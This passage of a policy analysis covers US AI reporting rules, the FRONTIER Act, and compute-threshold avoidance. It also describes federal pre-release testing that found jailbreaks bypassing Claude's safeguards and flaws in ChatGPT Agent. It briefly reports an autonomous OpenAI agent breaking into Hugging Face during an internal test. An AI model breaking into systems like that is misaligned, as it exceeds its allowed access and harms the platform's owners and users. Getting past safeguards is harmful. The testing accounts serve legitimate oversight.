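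Industry commenters objected to the cost, to the risk that BIS would fail to keep the data secure, and to the legal basis.

The objection that reporting costs too much looks weak given BIS's figures. BIS may have underestimated the hours reporting takes, since it could ask about almost anything related to safety, but even ten times its estimate would cost a company about $1 million a year.

The security objection is much stronger. BIS would have held information on every leading American developer's planned training runs, cluster locations and measures for protecting model weights, all of which would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, but in the same draft it told companies to send their notices to an ordinary email address. Hackers whom Microsoft linked to China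 had broken into Commerce Secretary Raimondo's email the year before. A secure portal would have reduced the risk, and BIS could have added one to the final rule.

The dispute about legal authority was the most serious because it could have ended the whole scheme. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get the goods it needed for defence. Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the Act, including information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. President Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department passed it on to BIS. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

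BIS had to connect AI safety reports to the defence industry. It argued that makers of military aircraft, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will soon need the most powerful models. BIS said the government therefore had to know which companies could supply such models, whether the models were reliable enough for weapons, and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. It said the government also needed the red-teaming results, because it might have to invest in defences if hostile groups could use the models to develop weapons.

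Critics replied that the Act concerns production and that Biden was using it to supervise a civilian industry. BIS's description of its usual surveys gives this objection some support. Most cover employment, supply chains, finances and production, sometimes with "a few non-standard questions". A permanent quarterly duty to report on dangerous capabilities goes far beyond that. Courts had also become less likely to accept an agency's reading of its own powers, because in June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled in *Loper Bright* that judges must interpret statutes for themselves.

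In a court challenge, the government would probably have had the stronger case on its questions about training plans, clusters and the protection of weights, because section 705 is broadly worded and these questions relate to supply. Its open-ended questions about safety would have been harder to defend. No court ruled on whether section 705 authorized the questions before Trump revoked the order.

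The choice of statute also limited what the reports could achieve. Section 705 is a law for collecting information about industrial capacity. It gave BIS no obvious power to require tests that a company had not already run, and no power to delay a release.

### After January 2025

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, including the instruction on which the survey and the draft rule were based. Three days later he ordered agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own AI policy. The draft never became a final rule. BIS has not announced a second AI survey of this kind, and it does not seem to have said what it did with the replies to the first.

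Even after the revocation, the Commerce Department could send AI developers another mandatory questionnaire without a new executive order, because BIS's authority to survey industry comes from the Defense Production Act and the 2012 delegation. This depends on Congress continuing to renew the part of the Act that grants the authority.

Companies could anticipate the end of the reporting requirement. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and two months later BIS published a draft rule that it had little chance of finalizing before the election. Developers therefore had good reason to wait that autumn before building permanent reporting teams.

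### Whether any report changed anything

No public evidence shows that a report to the Commerce Department changed a training run, a safeguard or a government decision. That could mean the reports had no effect, or that nobody has released the evidence. How likely each explanation is depends on the kind of effect.

An effect on training or release would be easier to notice than other effects. If officials had persuaded a company to postpone a model, the company could have told the public, and it might have wanted the credit. Several people would have known, and some of them have since left government or the companies. No such account has appeared, which is modest evidence that nothing dramatic happened. This is also what one would expect from a reporting duty that involved a single survey, required no tests and gave officials no power to intervene.

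Managers who had to tell the government how they protected model weights may have found the description embarrassing and tightened the protection before replying. A smaller change like this would leave no trace, because neither they nor BIS would have had reason to announce it.

The effects inside the government are almost impossible to judge from outside. BIS held the survey replies and also wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, so its officials may well have drawn on the replies, but the public evidence suggests they did not. Eight months after the survey, BIS said publicly only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It cited Epoch AI's public tracker for its claim about how few models had reached 10²⁶. Confidentiality may explain both choices. If it does not, officials had learned little from the survey that was not already available online.

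The sources on the order's implementation do not settle this because they cover a different matter. A Stanford University tracker, for instance, recorded whether agencies carried out their instructions.

### The FRONTIER Act

A reporting duty in a statute would remain in force under a new president unless Congress repealed it. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft on AI on 4 June 2026 and then divided it into separate bills. Saxena reports that they introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

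The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill counts toward this total any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the developer adds later, which settles one of the counting problems in BIS's draft.

Larger companies have more duties. A *large* frontier developer is one that, over the past three years and together with its affiliates, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a *very large* developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

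| Report | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a model, with its risk assessments | Every frontier developer | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger | Commerce Department; states that opt in |
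| Summary of catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models | Large developers | At least every three months, unless the department agrees to another schedule | Commerce Department; states that opt in |
| Audit of compliance with the developer's own safety framework | Large developers | Yearly | The public, with redactions |
| Assessment of whether the safeguards are adequate, by a licensed outside organisation | Very large developers | At least every six months | Commerce Department; the public, with redactions |

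The bill defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Companies would report to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to review every report from a developer.

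Biden's order produced reports of plans and test results, while the FRONTIER Act would mostly produce reports of incidents. Events in July 2026 show how much this difference matters. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models, including one it had not released, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Under BIS's draft, OpenAI's next notice would have been due on 15 October, and its answers to any questions about the breach perhaps a month later. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that a critical safety incident had occurred. The breach would probably have qualified as "loss of control", although the bill does not define that term.

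A rival bill, Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, might not have required a report of the breach. It would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but it would exclude incidents that occur during red-teaming or other structured testing and would cover only systems offered to outsiders, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the breach without either law, so a reporting duty would matter most for incidents that companies would rather not disclose.

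The FRONTIER Act omits several things that Biden's order covered. Cluster owners would have nothing to report unless they trained a frontier model. The Act has no lower threshold for biological models, and a model trained only on protein sequences would probably not count as a general-purpose model anyway. Developers would not have to announce their training runs months ahead. A large developer would have to register each year before developing or operating a frontier model, but the registration covers its owners, addresses and contacts, not its plans. Officials would therefore usually learn about a model close to its release, or after an incident.

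The Under Secretary could raise the threshold by regulation, and would have to consider whether to do so at least every two years, but lowering it would take another act of Congress. That restriction is odd when training keeps getting more efficient. Osier, Larkfield's hypothetical rival, would be exempt under this bill just as it was under Biden's order.

The bill is much stronger on enforcement. The maximum civil penalty for most violations is $1 million per violation per day. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, which would give employees something close to the channel the Future of Life Institute wanted. However, the Under Secretary would not have to read these reports. A separate bill would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation, but no committee has yet taken it up for amendment and a vote.

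The bill would also connect the reports to the Commerce Secretary's new power to suspend work on a model. A licensed assessor that found that a very large developer's model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

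From 2028 the Under Secretary would have to send Congress an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents. The report would at least show how many incidents companies reported, although with so few developers the department might have to leave out most of the detail. No such report exists for the 2024 survey.

As of early December 2026, the bill remains in the House, where the Speaker referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. LegiScan's copy of the *FRONTIER Act* listed five sponsors from both parties. Saxena reported that Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing and a December vote as part of a larger package, but the bill's authors no longer agree on the text.

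They disagree mainly about state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, a clause the sponsors aimed at laws such as California's and New York's. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would override only weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not yet released new bill text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

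Lieu wants his own bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and he has said he would reject a federal standard that prevents states from doing more. That position fits Trahan's outline better than the bill she and Obernolte introduced. Unless the House acts in the next few weeks, she will have to introduce the revised version in the new Congress.

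## Whether developers changed their training runs to stay under a threshold

A developer can avoid a reporting requirement that starts at 10²⁶ operations by stopping its training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵. Whether it would want to depends on how burdensome the requirement is and how much capability it would lose with the smaller run. Under BIS's draft rule, reporting would have cost each company roughly $100,000 a year. A company that pays more than $100 million for a training run would be very unlikely to weaken its model to save that amount. It might do so to keep its plans from the government, or because it expected stricter requirements to follow. The FRONTIER Act, with its audits and daily fines, would give developers a much stronger reason to stay under a threshold.

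### Ways to stay under the line

Staying under the threshold raises a model's loss less when the planned run is just above it than when it is far above. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, ends its run at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Its simplest option is to stop at 9.9 × 10²⁵, which would use 17.5% less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* relies on a published scaling law under which a model's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15, so Larkfield's loss would be only about 3% higher. A developer that had planned a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would have to cut it by 80% and accept a loss about 27% higher.

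Larkfield could also split the work by training a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, continuing on general data for another 4 × 10²⁵, and calling the second stage fine-tuning. Biden's order did not say whether fine-tuning counted. The paper proposes counting it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, which is roughly the increase that lowers loss by 2%, the smallest improvement the paper treats as distinguishable from noise. Larkfield's second stage, at 50%, would count, while ordinary fine-tuning would stay far below the limit. Larkfield could also use *model expansion*, which means growing a small trained model into a larger one instead of starting from scratch. The paper estimates that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%, and even a 20% reduction would bring Larkfield's run below the threshold.

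The paper estimates that a developer can usually cut training compute about a hundredfold by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than would be most economical. Larkfield would pay for that extra inference every time somebody asked its model a question, so this approach suits a model with a few demanding customers better than one with millions of users.

Distillation can reduce compute by up to about tenfold, according to the same paper. It would not have helped Larkfield under Biden's order if training the large "teacher" model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, because the reporting duty applied to training a model whether or not the company released it. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the EU's AI Act leaves more room because it covers only what a company places on the market, so a developer could keep the teacher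 in-house and sell the smaller "student" model.

The easiest way to stay under a threshold is to choose a favourable way of counting, as Larkfield could have done by treating a multiplication and an addition as one operation. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues found no standard method of measuring training compute across different kinds of model. They warn that every legal definition encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

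### The bunching test

Economists who study tax avoidance look for *bunching*. Suppose businesses must charge a sales tax once their turnover passes $100,000 a year. The number of businesses changes fairly gradually with turnover, so about as many should report $98,000 as $102,000. If far more report $98,000, some of them are probably turning away customers or hiding sales. Economists use the counts well away from the threshold to estimate how many businesses to expect just below it, then test whether the actual number is too high to be due to chance.

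The same test could work for AI models. Suppose that without any threshold, about four models on average would fall between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. If developers make their decisions independently, the number would vary by chance according to a Poisson distribution. Eight or more models would appear 5.1% of the time and nine or more 2.1% of the time, so an analyst would need to count at least nine to call the excess significant at the 5% level.

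This test is weak. If avoidance doubled the expected number to eight, the analyst would still count nine or more only 41% of the time. The test also detects only developers that stop just short of the threshold, so it would miss one that managed with a tenth of the compute and landed far below the band. Models can also bunch together for reasons unrelated to avoidance, for instance because several companies bought computing clusters of the same size and ran them for three months.

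Errors in outsiders' estimates make avoidance much harder to detect. Suppose five developers cut their runs to 9 × 10²⁵, which on average would raise the count from four to nine. If estimates fall within a factor of two of the truth 90% of the time, with errors spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, they would place only about half of those five models in the band. At a factor of three, they would place 37% in the band, 44% above the threshold and the rest too low. In that case the analyst would expect to count about six models, and six or more would turn up by chance 21% of the time even if no developer had cut a run. For the expected count to reach nine, around ten developers would have to cut their runs with errors of a factor of two, and around thirteen with errors of a factor of three.

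Epoch AI's *Estimation* rates its best compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of three, its middle grade to within a factor of ten, and its lowest to within a factor of 31. If estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, about 26 developers would have to change their training runs to stay under the threshold before an analyst could expect to see nine models in the band.

One of Epoch's methods also tends to hide the behaviour the test is meant to detect. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch may infer training compute from the model's benchmark scores. If a developer stayed under the threshold by using compute more efficiently, its model's scores would be unusually high for the compute used, so the method would overestimate the compute and could wrongly place the model above the threshold.

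### What Epoch's estimates show

No published study seems to have applied the bunching test to a compute threshold. A rough version is possible with a list by Epoch AI of 33 models that it believes took at least 10²⁵ operations, ending around the middle of 2025. Epoch gives figures for 25 of them. Six lie between 1 and 1.25 × 10²⁵, and the rest fall as follows into bands that each span a factor of two:

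| Estimated training compute | Models | Which |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6 | Including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus |
| 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁵ | 7 | Including Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o |
| 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 4 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Behemoth, GPT-4.5 |
| 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ | 1 | Claude Opus 4 |
| 2 to 4 × 10²⁶ | 0 | |
| 4 to 8 × 10²⁶ | 1 | Grok 3 |

The band just below 10²⁶ holds four models. The bands on either side hold seven and one, an average of four, so there is no excess just below the threshold. Three of the four models are at 5.0 to 5.2 × 10²⁵, the bottom of the band, where a company trying to stay just under the threshold would have no reason to stop. GPT-4.5 is the closest to the threshold, at 6.4 × 10²⁵, and is probably the only one of the four that its developer trained mainly while Biden's order was in force.

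These figures don't rule out avoidance. Most are estimates that Epoch rates as middling in quality or worse, and Epoch gives no figure for the other eight models on the list, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. If five of those eight fell between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, the count in that range would reach nine.

Six models fall in the narrow range just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, about three times as densely as in the next band. If anything, this suggests the opposite of avoidance. But Epoch searched for models above 10²⁵, so its list has no comparable figures for those below. It mentions 22 more that it thinks are under the threshold but cannot confidently exclude. It also rounded up one of the six, Inflection-2.5, which it had directly estimated at 8.4 × 10²⁴.

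### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each whole-numbered GPT model as for the previous one. It probably used less for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. This makes GPT-5 the obvious first case to examine for whether a developer shrank a run to avoid regulation.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a commercial and technical explanation for the drop in compute. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found reinforcement-learning methods that made post-training productive enough to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch's illustration, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training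 with the new methods achieves the same performance as spending $200 million and $2 million with the old ones.

These new methods let OpenAI use less compute. According to Epoch, OpenAI did not apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because scaling them up takes many experiments, which need more time and compute on a bigger model, and a lot of specially designed data, which takes time to collect. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models kept beating its own at coding and people had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch analyst Josh You, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI was dismayed that GPT-4.5 wrote worse code than a smaller Anthropic model.

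Epoch's article relies on public information and doesn't mention regulation, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the threshold. The dates are better evidence that it did. By August 2025 the federal threshold had been gone for more than six months, and California had not yet enacted its own. If the federal requirement had been limiting the size of OpenAI's training runs, they should have grown after Trump removed it, but GPT-5's run was smaller. xAI probably trained Grok 3 while the order was in force, using an estimated 4.6 times the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

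It is unclear whether GPT-4.5 was below the 10²⁶ threshold. Epoch lists its training compute as 6.4 × 10²⁵, but guesses in an article that it cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which would suggest compute well above the threshold.

Epoch thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller, since OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In another analysis, Epoch AI puts final training runs at about a tenth of the 2024 total. A threshold on training compute therefore applied to a small and movable part of OpenAI's computing. Caputo (2025) makes a related point about rules that rely on pre-training. Regulators could roughly foresee a model's abilities by watching who was scaling up pre-training, and they lose that advance notice if progress moves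 elsewhere, whether or not any developer is trying to avoid the rules.

Epoch expected the shift to be temporary because the gains that post-training could deliver with little compute would run out within about a year. It expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for its training compute.

### What developers and smaller firms have said and done

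No developer seems to have said in a public comment, testimony or a company filing that it changed a training run because of a compute threshold. Companies that had done so would have little reason to advertise it, so their silence is weaker evidence than the absence of stories about delayed releases. Developers have described other constraints. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, saying that the company trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single cluster had enough computing power. Splitting a run that way could also have kept each site under Biden's cluster threshold, which applied to machines in one data centre, and an outsider could not have told which motive was behind it.

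In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected the EU's 10²⁵ threshold to catch more companies than its drafters had planned for, and said the French start-up Mistral was probably already above it. Epoch's list includes twelve developers, among them Mistral and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Epoch estimates that Mistral used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10²⁵ to train Mistral Large 2, released a few months later. EU negotiators had agreed on the threshold before either model came out, although the duties did not apply until August 2025. One company's increase in compute doesn't show how small firms in general respond, and nobody seems to have surveyed them.

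Firms that fine-tune other companies' models did not need to change their training runs to stay under the federal order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The largest model in Epoch's list whose weights anyone could download in 2024 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A firm would have needed another 6.2 × 10²⁵ to bring it up to the threshold, more than one and a half times what Meta had used. By the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models, and presumably almost all of them took a tiny fraction of that much computation.

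### Fewer published figures

Developers now publish less about training compute than they did a few years ago. OpenAI gave the figure for GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld it for GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. By September 2024, most well-known commercial models had no published figure, according to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024). Epoch describes only one of the totals for the 33 models on its list, Inflection-2's, as reported directly in the developer's announcement. Developers disclose least about reasoning models. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of such models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

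The thresholds cannot have started the secrecy about training compute, because OpenAI stopped publishing its figures seven months before Biden signed his order, and companies already had a commercial reason to hide what their models cost. The thresholds may have added to it, since a developer near the line benefits when outsiders cannot tell which side it is on, although keeping its compute secret from the public would not have excused it from reporting to BIS.

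Uncertainty in outside estimates of training compute makes avoidance harder to detect. Epoch AI gives an 80% range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4o, and a range of 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ for Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video model. Testing whether training runs bunch just below a threshold therefore requires developers' own records. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring each company to calculate its compute both from its hardware and from the model's size and data, and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported total. BIS could have asked for both calculations under its draft rule, including for planned runs that a company later scaled back.

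## What federal testers found before release and what developers fixed

Training-compute records show how much computation was used to train a model, but officials have to test the model to find out what it can do. Since August 2024, federal staff have tested unreleased models with their developers' consent. This testing is the best evidence that the federal government has changed an AI product, although its clearest finding concerned a product already in use.

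### What the agreements allow

The August 2024 agreements that let NIST examine new models from Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding with its US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements with its British counterpart, the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI), according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that such memoranda are not legally binding.

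NIST's announcement mentions no deadline for fixing a problem and no power to stop a release. If testers had told Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, that its model still wrote working attacks after the three-week delay, Larkfield could have released the model the next day.

The announcement also leaves open who may publish the results. NIST published the first two sets itself, after the models had been released. In 2025 the companies described what the testers had found, and since June 2026 the White House has largely decided what CAISI may publish.

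On 5 May 2026 NIST announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, agreements now covered every major American frontier developer. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply versions with weakened or no safeguards, which lets testers measure what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

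### How a test runs

A technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describes their first joint test, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Staff first ran a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults in the set-up that might be limiting the model's performance. They corrected those faults, ran the full set and gave Anthropic their written findings before the release.

In many tests the model worked as an *agent*. Software gave it a task and a set of tools, then ran each command the model proposed and returned the result until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. On tasks where a user could easily check the answer, the testers allowed several attempts and counted one success as a pass. This makes sense when the concern is misuse, because a hacker needs only one successful attempt to break in.

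The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as showing that a model was safe or unsafe to release. They had tested a few kinds of ability over a short period and had not estimated how likely anyone was to cause harm.

### The two reports of late 2024

Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results four weeks later. They did the same for OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, 13 days after its release on 5 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* set each model's scores beside the best score among several existing models:

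| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model, November | o1 | Best comparison model, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
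| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the 40 hacking challenges, Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. That gap of 2.5 percentage points means very little, because the standard error on a score like Claude's is about seven points. The o1 model solved 18, including every challenge that any comparison model had solved and three in cryptography that none of them had. If o1 and the best comparison model were equally able, there would be about a 1 in 16 chance that o1 solved all four challenges on which they differed, so the gain was probably real but not certainly so.

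The comparison scores also changed between the two reports. Claude scored 57% at improving AI models in November, but in December none of the comparison models, including Claude, scored above 49%. On the British apprentice-level tasks, none of the four December comparison models had scored above 36% in November, but one scored 46% in December. NIST described the tests in nearly the same words both times. Presumably the testers had changed the tasks or the software around the models, and these changes moved the scores about as much as switching from one model to another did.

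In biology, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on all but one group of multiple-choice questions. When the American testers gave Claude specialist software, it did better than the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The same testers found that o1 did about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with the software. The UK institute kept its biology findings on both models private.

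The most worrying result was that *jailbreaks*, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, often worked on Claude. Most of the publicly known ones that the American testers tried succeeded, and the British testers, who also used jailbreaks of their own, could routinely get past the safeguards. NIST wrote that this was consistent with earlier research on other systems, so Anthropic probably learned little that it could not have found by running the public jailbreaks itself. The report on o1 covers three kinds of ability but not safeguards.

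Neither report documents a fix, before or after release. The testers gave both companies their findings early enough to fix problems before release, but Anthropic released Claude with safeguards that the testers had routinely bypassed. The companies may have made changes without announcing them.

### Fixes in 2025

Much better evidence of fixes appeared on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of their work with the two institutes.

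In July that year, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI's staff used early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. They found two previously unknown security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

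This is the clearest documented case of a federal test improving an AI product. The testers found specific flaws, OpenAI acted within a day, and there is little reason to think it would have fixed them otherwise, since it did not know about them. But the fix came after release, and the testers had first thought the flaws were useless to attackers. If they had stopped work on the day of release, OpenAI would not have learned of the flaws from them.

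Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are separate programs that screen conversations with its models and block attempts to get dangerous help. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of them on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five kinds of weakness that the government testers found. The company patched some of them and improved its filters to recognise disguised requests. One jailbreak worked on such a wide range of requests that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of blocking only that method. It was still using the most recent finding to make improvements when it published the account.

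Anthropic said that testers found weaknesses both before and after it deployed the models, but it did not date the individual fixes or say which institute found which weaknesses. Some fixes were probably in place when a model launched, but it is unclear how much CAISI contributed to them.

UK AISI did most of the work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May to August 2025 it repeatedly attacked prototypes of the protections for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. It filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to product fixes, better enforcement of usage rules and further training of the programs that detect misuse. Much of this happened before GPT-5 came out in August. This is strong evidence that testing by a government, in this case the British one, can improve a model before release.

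These accounts are limited as evidence because the companies wrote them and both had reason to show that voluntary cooperation works. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirmed that the agency's research had led to "concrete security improvements" but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. UK AISI did the same. OpenAI reported the British team's view that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, but it published no before-and-after measurement.

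It is also hard to know how many attackers the fixes stopped. OpenAI let the British testers read its safety monitor's internal reasoning and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. It acknowledged that real attackers would not have these advantages and that some failures would have been much harder to find without them.

Another federal agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a classifier from the start. The classifier detects attempts to misuse Anthropic's models for nuclear purposes. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that Anthropic is already running it on conversations with Claude, and that early data suggest it works well. Anthropic could hardly have built it alone with confidence, because much of the knowledge about what makes a nuclear question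 dangerous is secret.

### Evaluations published in 2026

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. NIST's figure also includes tests after release, so it does not show how many models CAISI tested early. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* noted that American officials did not say which models they had tested. However, OpenAI confirmed that it had handed over GPT-5.5 before release. The reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 seem to be the only full results the government has published on unreleased American models.

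The evaluations CAISI published in 2026 were of Chinese models it had tested after their release. In May it reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek's own report had shown competing with leading American models on a range of tests. CAISI chose its tests in advance so that it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. The model did worse on some reasoning, software and hacking tests that DeepSeek had left out. This gave officials information that DeepSeek's own report did not, but no fix seems to have followed.

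CAISI also published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. NIST cautioned that its estimate of the model's hacking ability came from a single test of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error than its estimates for other models. There is again no sign that the developer fixed anything.

In October Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, released a chemistry test it had built with the federal centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the test has 600 questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered roughly half of the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Scale published no list of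 fixes, but the results show developers a specific weakness, and the centre now has a test whose questions the models have not seen in training.

### What the tests added to developers' own

Developers publish a *system card* with each major model to summarize their tests and safeguards. These cards contain little about what federal testers contributed. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* notes that the two institutes tested the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet and that METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed it separately. It does not give the institutes' results, which are in their own report.

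By 2026, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI tested Fable and Mythos days before the government restricted access to them, but the test seems to have had little influence on that decision.

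A system card might not mention what CAISI found. CAISI may have concentrated on what the models could do for an attacker, which the companies describe elsewhere in their cards, or its findings may be classified. The 2025 cases suggest that CAISI adds most when it does something the developer cannot easily do. Its staff combined conventional hacking with knowledge of AI systems to break ChatGPT Agent, and the nuclear agency brought secret knowledge. Running public tests on Claude in 2024 added much less, though it gave the public a result that Anthropic had not produced.

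### Limits of testing before release

A developer can refuse to submit a model for testing, or submit it late. Anthropic let UK AISI test its earlier systems during development but withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from British testing until after its release in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. CAISI has no more legal power than UK AISI to demand a model.

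Testers usually get little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to a five-day window for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and received four business days. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that other outside testers often get 10 to 14 days' notice. Neither NIST nor the companies have said how long CAISI usually gets. The voluntary review under Trump's June order can last up to 30 days.

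Short tests tend to underestimate what a model can do. US AISI and UK AISI had limited time to test Claude, and they expected users to find better ways of using it and of getting past its safeguards than the testers had. They also spent far less on each task than a human expert would cost, so an attacker with a bigger budget might get more out of the model. The version of o1 they tested had trouble using tools, and NIST said that one better adapted to tools might score higher.

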